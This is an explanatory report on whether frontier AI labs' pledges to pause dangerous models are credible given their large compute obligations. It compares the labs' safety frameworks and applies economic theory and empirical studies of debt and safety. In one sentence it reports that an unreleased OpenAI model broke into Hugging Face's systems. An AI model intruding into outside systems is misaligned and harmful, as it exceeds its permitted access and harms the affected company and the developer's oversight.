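# Can AI labs' promises to pause be believed when they owe hundreds of billions for compute?

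## What have AI labs promised to pause, and when?

Several companies that build the most advanced AI systems have published promises to hold back a model, or in some cases stop building it, if it proves dangerous in some defined way before adequate safeguards exist. These companies have also signed contracts for computing power worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and they owe much of that money whether or not they use the machines. A lab that paused would therefore keep paying for computers while losing some of the income it was counting on to pay for them. Outside investors now have a direct stake in the outcome. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, and The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) put its value at $1.3 trillion after the first day of trading.

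### Pledges and bills

A developer usually writes its promise into a safety framework, a document that sets out its danger levels, safeguards and decision rules. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. Their common core is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add new safeguards. For example, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at its highest cyberattack threshold for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under a conditional pause pledge, the developer pauses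 training or release if a model reaches such a threshold before the safeguards are in place.

The bills come from compute obligations, which are payments a lab has contracted to make for chips, cloud capacity or data centres. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a critic's list that puts Anthropic's deals at $500 billion. Such a sum is hard to escape because of a contract term called take-or-pay, under which the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppose a lab contracts for $10 billion of computing a year with a minimum of $8 billion, then pauses and needs only $3 billion's worth. It still pays $8 billion. Without the term it would pay $3 billion, and the savings would offset part of the cost of pausing.

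A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect the promiser to keep, because when the time comes the promiser will still want to keep it or will be forced to. Pause pledges are easy to make while the threshold is years off. They are harder to keep once a model crosses it, with rivals close behind and the next payment to the cloud supplier due. The lab will pause then only if its leaders still think pausing is the better choice, or if somebody else can make them pause. Their sincerity when they wrote the pledge helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep it.

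### Four things a lab can stop

"Pause" covers several different acts, and they cost very different amounts.

A pause in training new models takes almost nothing from a lab's revenue in the month it begins, because customers are paying for models that already exist. The cost comes later, when a competitor has a new model to sell and the lab doesn't. Anthropic accepted this kind of cost when it postponed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November 2026 to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

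A lab can also stop using a finished model inside the company. Customers don't notice and the lab loses no income right away, but work on the next generation slows because labs rely on their own models for research and coding. This kind of pause also matters for safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which a promise to pause only sales would not have prevented.

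Withdrawing a model that customers already use costs a lab more than holding back a new one. Withdrawal cuts off the model's income immediately, whereas a lab that delays a release still earns money from its older models and loses only the growth it expected. Anthropic announced a pause of the second kind on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

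Finally, a lab can sell a model while withholding its riskiest functions. Anthropic runs filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it exempts some trusted users. The lab loses revenue immediately, but only a little, because the filters affect only customers who wanted the blocked functions. Labs can therefore promise this far more easily than they can promise to stop selling the model.

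### The joint promise at Seoul

The broadest pledge on paper is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 alongside a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. More had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

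The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to assess their models' risks before and during deployment. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, they also promised to define thresholds for "intolerable" risk and not to develop or deploy models beyond them. The last promise covers training as well as sale and makes no exception for what competitors do. Taken literally, it is stricter than most of what the same companies have since written for themselves.

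The pledge's weakness is that each company sets its own threshold. A developer never has to stop if it never declares a risk intolerable, and it can raise its threshold without breaking the pledge. The pledge is also voluntary, and there was already some reason to doubt such pledges when the companies made it. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, four large developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British testers that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

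### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to follow the industry recommendations unless other developers do too. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Earlier versions had no such condition. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

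The remaining duty to pause is in an appendix and applies to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, so that one year brings what two would have brought before. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough, since doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress.

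Two situations then oblige Anthropic to delay both development and deployment:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument. It will delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs.

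The first duty lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Mathur notes that Amodei has described leading American AI companies as often only a few months apart, which suggests a pause would last months at most. Because of the demand for "clear evidence," Anthropic also does not have to delay if it is unsure how close its rivals are.

Neither situation covers a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, although Anthropic uses that case to justify the whole design and considers it likely enough to prepare for. Normally the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. In such a race, if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The Trust, whose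 trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic must also publish its view of the competition and say what it has done to press for regulation.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had determined that the automated-research threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expects "from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in a document published with its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it believed this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. It is arguable whether a "highly capable" model, in the appendix's sense, is therefore imminent. If it is, what the clauses require depends on how close the competitors are.

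### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets two risk thresholds. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. This second rule covers training but allows it to continue if the safeguards are in place, and Astra has since gone on sale. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

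OpenAI may change its safety requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without similar protections. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) drew attention to this clause at the time. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. These are real constraints, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

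OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a newer set of gates. A model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees and then to outside customers, and it needs a safety review before each new stage. This is the clearest treatment of internal use as a separate decision that any of the five labs has offered. The wording is looser on who checks the reviewers, since the advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" be involved.

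### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 on 17 April, uses capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must review and approve a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough to release, before the company deploys the model broadly. The rule applies to release, the point at which a pause would reduce revenue soonest. Google DeepMind adds that its security measures will have their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the new version an improvement overall, but finds its governance section thin and its safeguards still dependent on internal judgment.

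Meta replaced its framework on 8 April 2026 and called the new one "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The thresholds are stricter, because those in the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* apply where a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, while the old ones applied where it would "uniquely enable" one. But Meta is now vaguer about what it will do when a model reaches the critical threshold. It used to say it "will stop development" if it could not make the model safe, and now says only that it will implement a table of measures.

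xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the Grok models, is the hardest to pin down. In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) sorts model behaviour into three groups: potential for abuse, concerning tendencies such as deceiving the user, and abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. It describes a strategy of evaluating and mitigating these, which is some distance from a promise to stop. The framework it replaced was no firmer, since xAI (2025) there set out thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

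The table sets the central clauses side by side.

| Developer | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | Exception for competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A "highly capable" model, plus a clear lead or rivals with strong safeguards | Development and deployment, as needed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust too if the case rests on rivals' risks | Built in: the duty depends on rivals' position and safeguards |
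| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" threshold | Deployment, until safeguards suffice | Management, on the advisory group's recommendation | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical" threshold | Development without sufficient safeguards | Management, as above | As above |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Planned broad deployment | Broad deployment, until approval of a safety case | Internal governance body | None in the approval rule |
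| Meta, April 2026 | Critical threshold, with risks Meta cannot mitigate | Depends on the listed measures; the clause no longer mentions stopping | No one named in the clause | None in the clause |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risky behaviour in three groups | No stop in the statement of strategy | No one named there | None there |

### Duties and intentions

OpenAI's rule against deploying a model at the High threshold is the most firmly worded of these pledges, followed by Google DeepMind's requirement of prior approval. Both apply whenever the company wants to release a model, and neither requires a finding about rivals first. Their weakness is that company insiders judge whether risk has been "sufficiently" minimised or a safety case is adequate.

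Anthropic's "we will delay" is worded just as firmly, but it applies only in a particular scenario, and the company concedes that in many cases it will not know whether it is in that scenario. Its unconditional commitments, which it can meet without pausing anything, are to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to keep its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as they are now.

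In every other case, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing", which is a statement of intent. Anthropic (2026) explains that it added wording to this effect in April, after readers' comments, to clarify that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company can without saying so. The safety goals in its public roadmap are weaker still, and Anthropic says they are not "hard commitments".

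OpenAI's most sweeping statement is also one of intent. Around the start of December 2026, it called for all leading developers to share a set of thresholds and to prove their safeguards adequate before passing the next one, so that careful companies would not lose commercially. It added that it would rather forgo superintelligence than risk humanity losing control, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI was stating a principle and inviting rivals to adopt it. Its duties in force are still those in its Preparedness Framework, which it said in August it was rewriting.

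Anthropic's policy may also change. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reported that the company's prospectus discussed possible updates to the policy "to keep humans in control of frontier model development". Such updates could make the pledge stricter. Whether a change tightens or loosens the pledge, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

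## Why would a large compute bill make a pause less likely?

For a lab with plenty of cash, a large compute bill should have almost no effect on the decision to pause, because the lab owes the same money whether it pauses or carries on.

### A cost on both sides

Suppose a lab has $10 billion in cash and a finished model that has crossed a capability threshold. It will take in $50 billion over the next year if it releases the model, or $30 billion if it holds the model back and sells only its older ones. Salaries and other running costs come to $10 billion either way. The lab's cash at the end of the year depends on its compute bill as follows.

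| Compute bill | Cash after release | Cash after a pause | Cost of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| $15 billion | $35 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| $35 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion short | $20 billion, and perhaps the company |

Pausing costs $20 billion in every row. Suppose the lab's leaders put the harm from releasing the model at $30 billion, counting lawsuits, lost trust and whatever weight they give to strangers' safety. They should pause whether they owe nothing or $15 billion, because the harm exceeds the cost of pausing. A chief executive who says the company can't pause because it owes $15 billion has miscalculated.

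The table leaves out the money a lab could save during a pause if it had no take-or-pay contract. A lab that could return $10 billion worth of machines when it paused would lose only $10 billion, so the contract does make a pause more expensive, even for a rich lab.

A $5 billion shortfall need not put a company out of business either. If investors believe the lab is worth hundreds of billions, somebody should be willing to lend it $5 billion. The objection therefore holds until outsiders refuse to put in more money, or will do so only on ruinous terms. They might refuse because of debt overhang, in which existing debts discourage new investment because part of the gain goes to existing creditors. *Optimal Ownership* (Hu, Yang and Zhu, 2025) describes how this typically leads shareholders to delay investments, since they bear the whole cost but share the benefit. A pause resembles such an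 investment because shareholders give up revenue now to protect the company's future value, and when a company is close to failure, much of that value belongs to its creditors.

### Where the bill comes back in

Leaders have more to lose from a pause if it would bankrupt the company. With a compute bill of $15 billion, they weigh a $20 billion loss against the harm of release. With a bill of $35 billion and no new lender, they would lose the whole company by pausing. If the company is worth $200 billion to its owners, leaders who would have paused to avoid $30 billion of harm will now pause only if they estimate the harm at close to $200 billion.

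A lab can reach that point without losing any customers. It has to order computing capacity well before it needs it, so it bases the size of the order on the revenue it expects by then. Say its bills are $15 billion this year, $30 billion next year and $45 billion the year after, and it planned for revenue of $30 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion. With running costs of $10 billion a year, the plan leaves a surplus every year. If a pause holds revenue at $30 billion, the lab makes $5 billion in the first year, loses $10 billion in the second and loses $25 billion in the third. If it started with $10 billion in cash, it ends up $20 billion short, so a long pause would bankrupt it, though a short one would do little damage.

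Outside investors can cover the gap for a while, but they are paying for growth, so a pause weakens their reason to invest when the lab most needs their money. They also can't easily tell why a lab has paused. A lab whose new model disappointed could claim to be holding it back for safety, and investors who suspect this will offer less even to a lab that is telling the truth.

A large bill may also reflect what a lab's leaders already expected. A chief executive who thought a year-long pause quite likely would sign for less capacity, or pay extra for the right to cancel. One who expects to keep building larger models will sign for more, and investors who share that view will back that person. Labs with the largest bills may then be the least likely to pause because of who runs them, even if the bills put no pressure on anyone. If heavily committed labs weaken their pledges more often, the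 debt may be the cause, or the leaders' earlier beliefs may explain both the debt and the weakening. Competition between labs could produce the same pattern.

### Promises that stop making sense

Even a lab with no debts might break a pledge to pause, because of what economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that this can happen even to a government that knows exactly what its policies will do and never changes its goals.

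One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but if people do build, its best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Announcing beforehand that there will be no dams does not help, because everyone can see that the government will change its mind once the houses are up. Kydland and Prescott observe that a law against building on the plain would solve the problem.

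Their second example is patents. Once somebody has invented a product, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. But a government that cancelled patents for this reason would soon have few new inventions.

Both examples rest on a simple two-period model. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose that period's policy takes the first period as given, and so ignores how expectations of the policy affected what people did earlier. Kydland and Prescott prove that this does no harm only if people's earlier decisions didn't depend on the policy they expected, or if those decisions made no difference to the policymaker's goal. The problem arises even though their policymaker considers the whole future at every step, because nothing makes a later policymaker honour the expectations on which people have already acted.

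A lab that pledges to pause if it develops a dangerous model may gain trust from staff, customers and regulators straight away. By the time such a model appears, the lab has already had most of that benefit, but the cost of pausing is still to come. Meanwhile, its suppliers have been building data centres because they expect it to keep growing. Once the data centres exist and the lab has promised to pay for them, pausing is a worse choice for the lab than it was when it made the pledge.

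But the lab's position differs somewhat from the government's. The lab signs the contracts itself, so it could have limited its bill by ordering less compute. It also expects to make further promises, which people will be less likely to believe if it breaks this one. And when Kydland and Prescott's government builds the dams, it is doing what is best for the public once the houses are there, whereas a lab that abandons a pause does what is best for itself, and people outside it bear much of the risk.

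### Gambling with the creditors' money

Debt can also change how much risk a company's owners want to take. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) analysed the costs, including those of debt, that arise because the people who run a company act on behalf of those who finance it. Debt has this effect because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put in.

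Suppose a company must repay $100 million next year and can choose between two projects. The safe one will bring in $110 million. The risky one has an even chance of bringing in $200 million or nothing, an average of $100 million, so a company without debts would choose the safe one. But after the debt is repaid, the indebted company's shareholders would get only $10 million from the safe project. The risky one would give them $100 million half the time and nothing the other half, or $50 million on average. They prefer the worse project because the lenders bear the loss if it fails. The lenders would receive $100 million from the safe project but only $50 million on average from the risky one.

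For an AI lab, the gamble would be releasing a model whose dangers it has not contained. If nothing goes wrong, the revenue pays the suppliers and enriches the shareholders, but if something goes badly wrong, the company may fail and leave its suppliers and the public with the rest of the loss.

Shareholders' incentive to bet the company depends on how much they still have to lose, and at present they have a great deal. Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading, while one critic's list put its deals at $500 billion, due over several years. Owners in that position don't want to take that risk. The incentive would grow if the valuation fell a long way, which could happen in a pause, since the price presumably depends on growth.

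Debt hardly matters in the worst cases. If a catastrophe did $5 trillion of damage, the owners of a $1.3 trillion company would lose at most $1.3 trillion, even if the company had no debt. Limited liability already lets them ignore most of the harm, and a compute bill only slightly reduces the most they could lose.

The textbook case also fits poorly because its lenders want caution, so they charge more or write restrictions into the loan. A cloud supplier may not want the kind of caution a pause requires. A risky release might prevent the lab from paying, but a long pause very probably would, so a supplier concerned only with being paid may well prefer the release.

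### Debt and competition

Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, applied the same reasoning to companies that compete with one another. In their model, two rivals first choose how much debt to carry and then how much to produce. Only afterwards does each find out how good its market is. A company that earns too little to pay its debts goes bankrupt, and its creditors take whatever it has earned. The value of the company to its shareholders is then

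$$V = \int_{\hat z}^{\bar z} \left[ R(q_1, q_2, z) - D \right] f(z)\, dz$$

Here *R* is the company's operating profit, which depends on its own output, its rival's output and luck (*z*), and *D* is the company's debt. The function *f* gives the probability of each degree of luck, and z̄ is the best luck possible. The lower limit, ẑ, is the luck at which profit just covers the debt. With worse luck the shareholders get nothing, so they leave those outcomes out of their calculation.

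More debt raises ẑ, the level of market conditions at which the company can just repay what it owes. Shareholders then care about a smaller set of more favorable outcomes, and choose the output that suits those. Brander and Lewis assume that extra output is normally more profitable when the market is good, so more debt leads to more output. The rival expects this and produces somewhat less. Borrowing therefore works as a commitment to compete hard, and a company might borrow partly for that reason.

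Much of this fits the AI industry, where a few leading labs compete closely and decide what to build before they know how much customers will pay. Brander and Lewis say their model would work as well for competition in research as in quantity. For a lab, "output" would mean how many AI models it releases and how soon. A lab that will fail unless the market turns out well has little reason to plan for a bad one.

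The effect can reverse, though, if extra effort raises profits more in bad markets than in good ones. Brander and Lewis give the example of advertising, which may do more for sales when demand is weak. If labs release models mainly to win back customers in a slump, more debt would make them release fewer. In *Bankruptcy cost and the theory of oligopoly*, Brander and Lewis (1988) later included the cost of bankruptcy itself. They found that output rises with debt if that cost is fixed, but if it grows in proportion to the shortfall, output first falls and then rises as debt increases.

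The biggest mismatch is that Brander and Lewis's model assumes each company already has its equipment, whereas an AI lab's main decision is how much compute to order. They note that if companies could choose their equipment too, they would have a reason to invest in whatever made each extra unit cheaper to produce, which would also commit them to competing harder. A take-or-pay contract does this, because once a lab has paid for the machines, training another model or serving another customer on them costs very little extra. This pushes even labs in no danger of bankruptcy to keep their machines busy.

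Brander and Lewis also mention that a company might try to drive an indebted rival into insolvency. The leaders of a lab with large bills due would know that pausing would give competitors a chance to do this.

All of this assumes that the debt stays in place. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) adds renegotiation to the Brander and Lewis model. Companies can undo a contract whenever both sides would gain, which may stop it from working as a commitment if both have the same information, but generally doesn't if one side knows more than the other. A lab in a pause may well know more than its supplier. If the supplier cannot tell whether the lab has found a real danger or only wants a cheaper contract, it has a reason to insist on the original terms.

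### Evidence from airlines

AI labs have paused too rarely for researchers to test this directly. The nearest evidence comes from industries where researchers can compare a company's finances with its safety record.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's number of accidents in a year with its operating margin the year before, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of sales. Using the previous year's margin reduces the risk that the result reflects accidents lowering profits. She controlled for the length of flights, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over time. An airline with a margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents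 per million departures instead of 3.42.

Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average and found that it had more accidents after its less profitable years. This tested whether profits and safety were linked only because good managers produce both. With this comparison, the estimated effect became larger and more precise.

The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest. She offers two possible reasons, of which only the first could also apply to AI labs. Large airlines may find it easier to raise money, as would the leading labs as long as investors like them. Or the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator, may have inspected large airlines more strictly, and AI labs have no inspector of that kind.

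Profit is also not the same as debt. Rose tested whether reports of dangerous incidents short of an accident depended on how comfortably profits covered interest payments, and could not rule out that there was no effect. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) summarises work by Dionne and colleagues (1997), who found some sign that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. This is roughly what the fixed-bill objection predicts, since debt did not seem to matter until a company was close to ruin.

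Madsen later examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their results were either much better or much worse than their recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% gap between an airline's performance and its profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The riskiest airlines were the ones near their target. Madsen doubts that anyone at those airlines consciously chose to cut safety to reach it. If labs behave similarly, safety might suffer most when the revenue needed for the next bill is just within reach, well before insolvency.

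### Evidence from factories and other workplaces

Cohn and Wardlaw joined worker injury records from an official American survey to company accounts for 2002 to 2009, giving 43,721 yearly observations of 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies. They compared each workplace with itself over time, allowing for trends in its industry and state. When a company's debts rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher than average, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. In industries that rely heavily on buildings and machinery, total injuries were 7.7% higher.

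Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries but future debt didn't, so injuries were probably not driving the borrowing. Even so, Cohn and Wardlaw say these results are not strong evidence that debt causes injuries. A company's cash holdings made no difference once the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time.

The study therefore used three events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, it compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The percentages below are the estimated effects of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

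| Event | Affected workplaces | Change in injuries | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those whose parent company had foreign profits | 8.7% lower with more cash | Matching within the same industry gives a similar but less certain estimate |
| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Those whose parent company had a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% higher with less cash | The two groups differed, and their injury rates were already moving differently |
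| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% lower with more cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, in 19 companies |

Each test has a different flaw, but the results agree. In the two cases where Cohn and Wardlaw could check, the tax holiday and the oil price, the effect was also larger at companies with more debt. The credit freeze is the closest match for a lab in a pause, because it affected companies whose payments came due when they could not easily raise new money.

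Companies seem to have made these cuts at their own expense. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a company's value falls by 6.1% when its injury rate rises by one standard deviation, though they warn that something else, such as poor management, could explain the drop. They think managers who are short of cash cut safety spending first because it pays off slowly and in ways that are hard to measure. In *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, published by Canadian Occupational Safety, Wardlaw says companies in this position often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". A voluntary pause pledge is a very soft claim, because no court will enforce it as it would a cloud contract.

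Lenders may make safety worse when they step in. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, conditions that the borrower must meet, and a breach gives the lender more say over the business. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries and illness among ordinary employees rise after a breach because financially cautious lenders push for cost cuts.

By contrast, Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt violated fewer workplace safety rules. Some economists would expect this because they think debt forces managers to be more disciplined. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study did not compare companies with themselves over time, and that a company can become more dangerous without breaking a rule. They also cite Nie and Zhao, who found that deaths in Chinese coal mines rose with debt. On balance, the evidence suggests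 that financial pressure does reduce safety, but modestly.

### Cutting care and calling a halt

Product recalls look like better evidence on pauses, because a recall is a decision to withdraw something from sale. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. The paper's tests include two events that cut cash flow across whole industries. Companies with more debt falling due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls.

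Kini and colleagues interpret the higher number of recalls at companies with more debt as a sign that these companies make less safe products, though it could also mean that they are more willing to stop selling. The number of recalls depends both on how often a company makes a defective product and on how willing it is to withdraw one. To learn how debt might affect a pause, a researcher would need to know what companies did after they found a defect, and whether those with more debt took longer to act.

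*The decision to recall* is more directly relevant. It finds that how well managers in the medical device industry understand the cause of a fault affects whether they recall the device, partly by changing how costly they think the recall will be. Expected cost therefore influences the decision even when people's health is at stake, but the study does not show that a company's debts do.

A warranty, like a pause pledge, is a promise to people outside the company that may prove expensive later. *Contracting with nonfinancial stakeholders and corporate capital structure* finds that companies with more debt offer weaker warranties, though only in manufacturing. Companies that give warranties also have the lowest debts. Debt may lead companies to promise less, but it is equally possible that companies that intend to honour their promises avoid borrowing much. A lab that wanted people to believe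 its pledge could do the same.

In these samples, a change of one standard deviation in a company's finances moved accidents or injuries by roughly 5% to 12%. None of the companies resembles a young one that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, so there is no good reason to apply those percentages to an AI lab deciding whether to pause. Take-or-pay contracts may not count as debt in a lab's accounts, so a study that measured borrowing in the usual way could also miss most of what the lab owes.

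A pause is also a single decision by a few named people, often made in public after a written promise, while a maintenance budget shrinks through many small choices that nobody has to announce. The publicity should make abandoning a pause harder than trimming a budget. But the cost of a pause comes all at once, and the leaders can see exactly how large it is.

The studies are probably more useful on what happens before anyone has to decide on a pause. Under most of the pledges, company insiders judge whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Those judgements depend on testing, which takes time and staff and has benefits that are slow to appear and hard to measure. A lab short of money might give its testers two weeks when they asked for six, or accept a safeguard it would once have rejected. It could do both without breaking its pledge, and the question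 of a pause might never come up.

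## How much would fall due during a pause, and how long could a lab pay?

Anthropic has enough money to stop selling its models for several months and still pay every supplier, but not enough for a pause of several years unless its revenue keeps growing. Both conclusions come from figures that Anthropic had to publish before it could sell shares, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable.

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion under purchase commitments and leases in the year to 30 September 2027, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. These obligations total $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), which took the figures from a prospectus amendment dated 10 November. The total is nearly twice the $500 billion on the critic's list mentioned earlier.

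### Why the published totals differ

The first total reported was $518 billion, which Reuters found in a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carried the report in September. The total covered six suppliers: Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion), the chipmaker Broadcom (about $161.2 billion in equipment leases), xAI (up to $84.5 billion) and the chipmaker AMD (more than $20 billion). Anthropic told investors that it could not cancel about 80% of the total, or would have to pay it regardless of use. It was presumably referring to the first four deals, which come to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total.

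Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October but left its total compute commitments blank (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). Reporters' own totals differ because they counted different contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) starts from $417 billion of commitments and adds $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity due to start between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included.

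The $807 billion figure is an upper limit on what Anthropic could pay, because it includes agreements whose final cost depends on, for example, how much capacity the supplier delivers. The Indian Express (2026) credits the figure to The New York Times, while IBTimes UK credits it to MarketWatch.

Anthropic filled in the blank on 2 November with $895.4 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, traces this number to Amendment No. 1 to the company's registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. The number covers contracts signed both before and after 30 September, including October's deals. Some older deals had also grown. For example, Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion in the confidential draft to $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion on 2 November.

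The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed price, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). These presumably include the later capacity that Forlini counted. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) identifies that capacity as Google chips and also places it outside the total, so part of Forlini's figure falls outside Anthropic's. If every deal went ahead at its estimated price, Anthropic would pay more than $1 trillion.

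| Total | Made public | Who added it up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, in a confidential draft | Six suppliers, some on smaller contracts than they have now |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | Fortune | $417 billion of commitments, plus later Google chips without a fixed price |
| Up to $807 billion | 26 October | The New York Times; MarketWatch | Maximum sums, including deals that depend on conditions |
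| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic | Purchase commitments and leases, including October's; nothing without a fixed price |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | Anthropic | Purchase commitments and leases, updated |

### How much of the bill is firm

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as finance, buildings and regulatory approval, Infobae reports. The other $681.6 billion, or 76%, is firm. That share is close to the 80% in September's draft, but the firm amount has grown by more than $250 billion since then.

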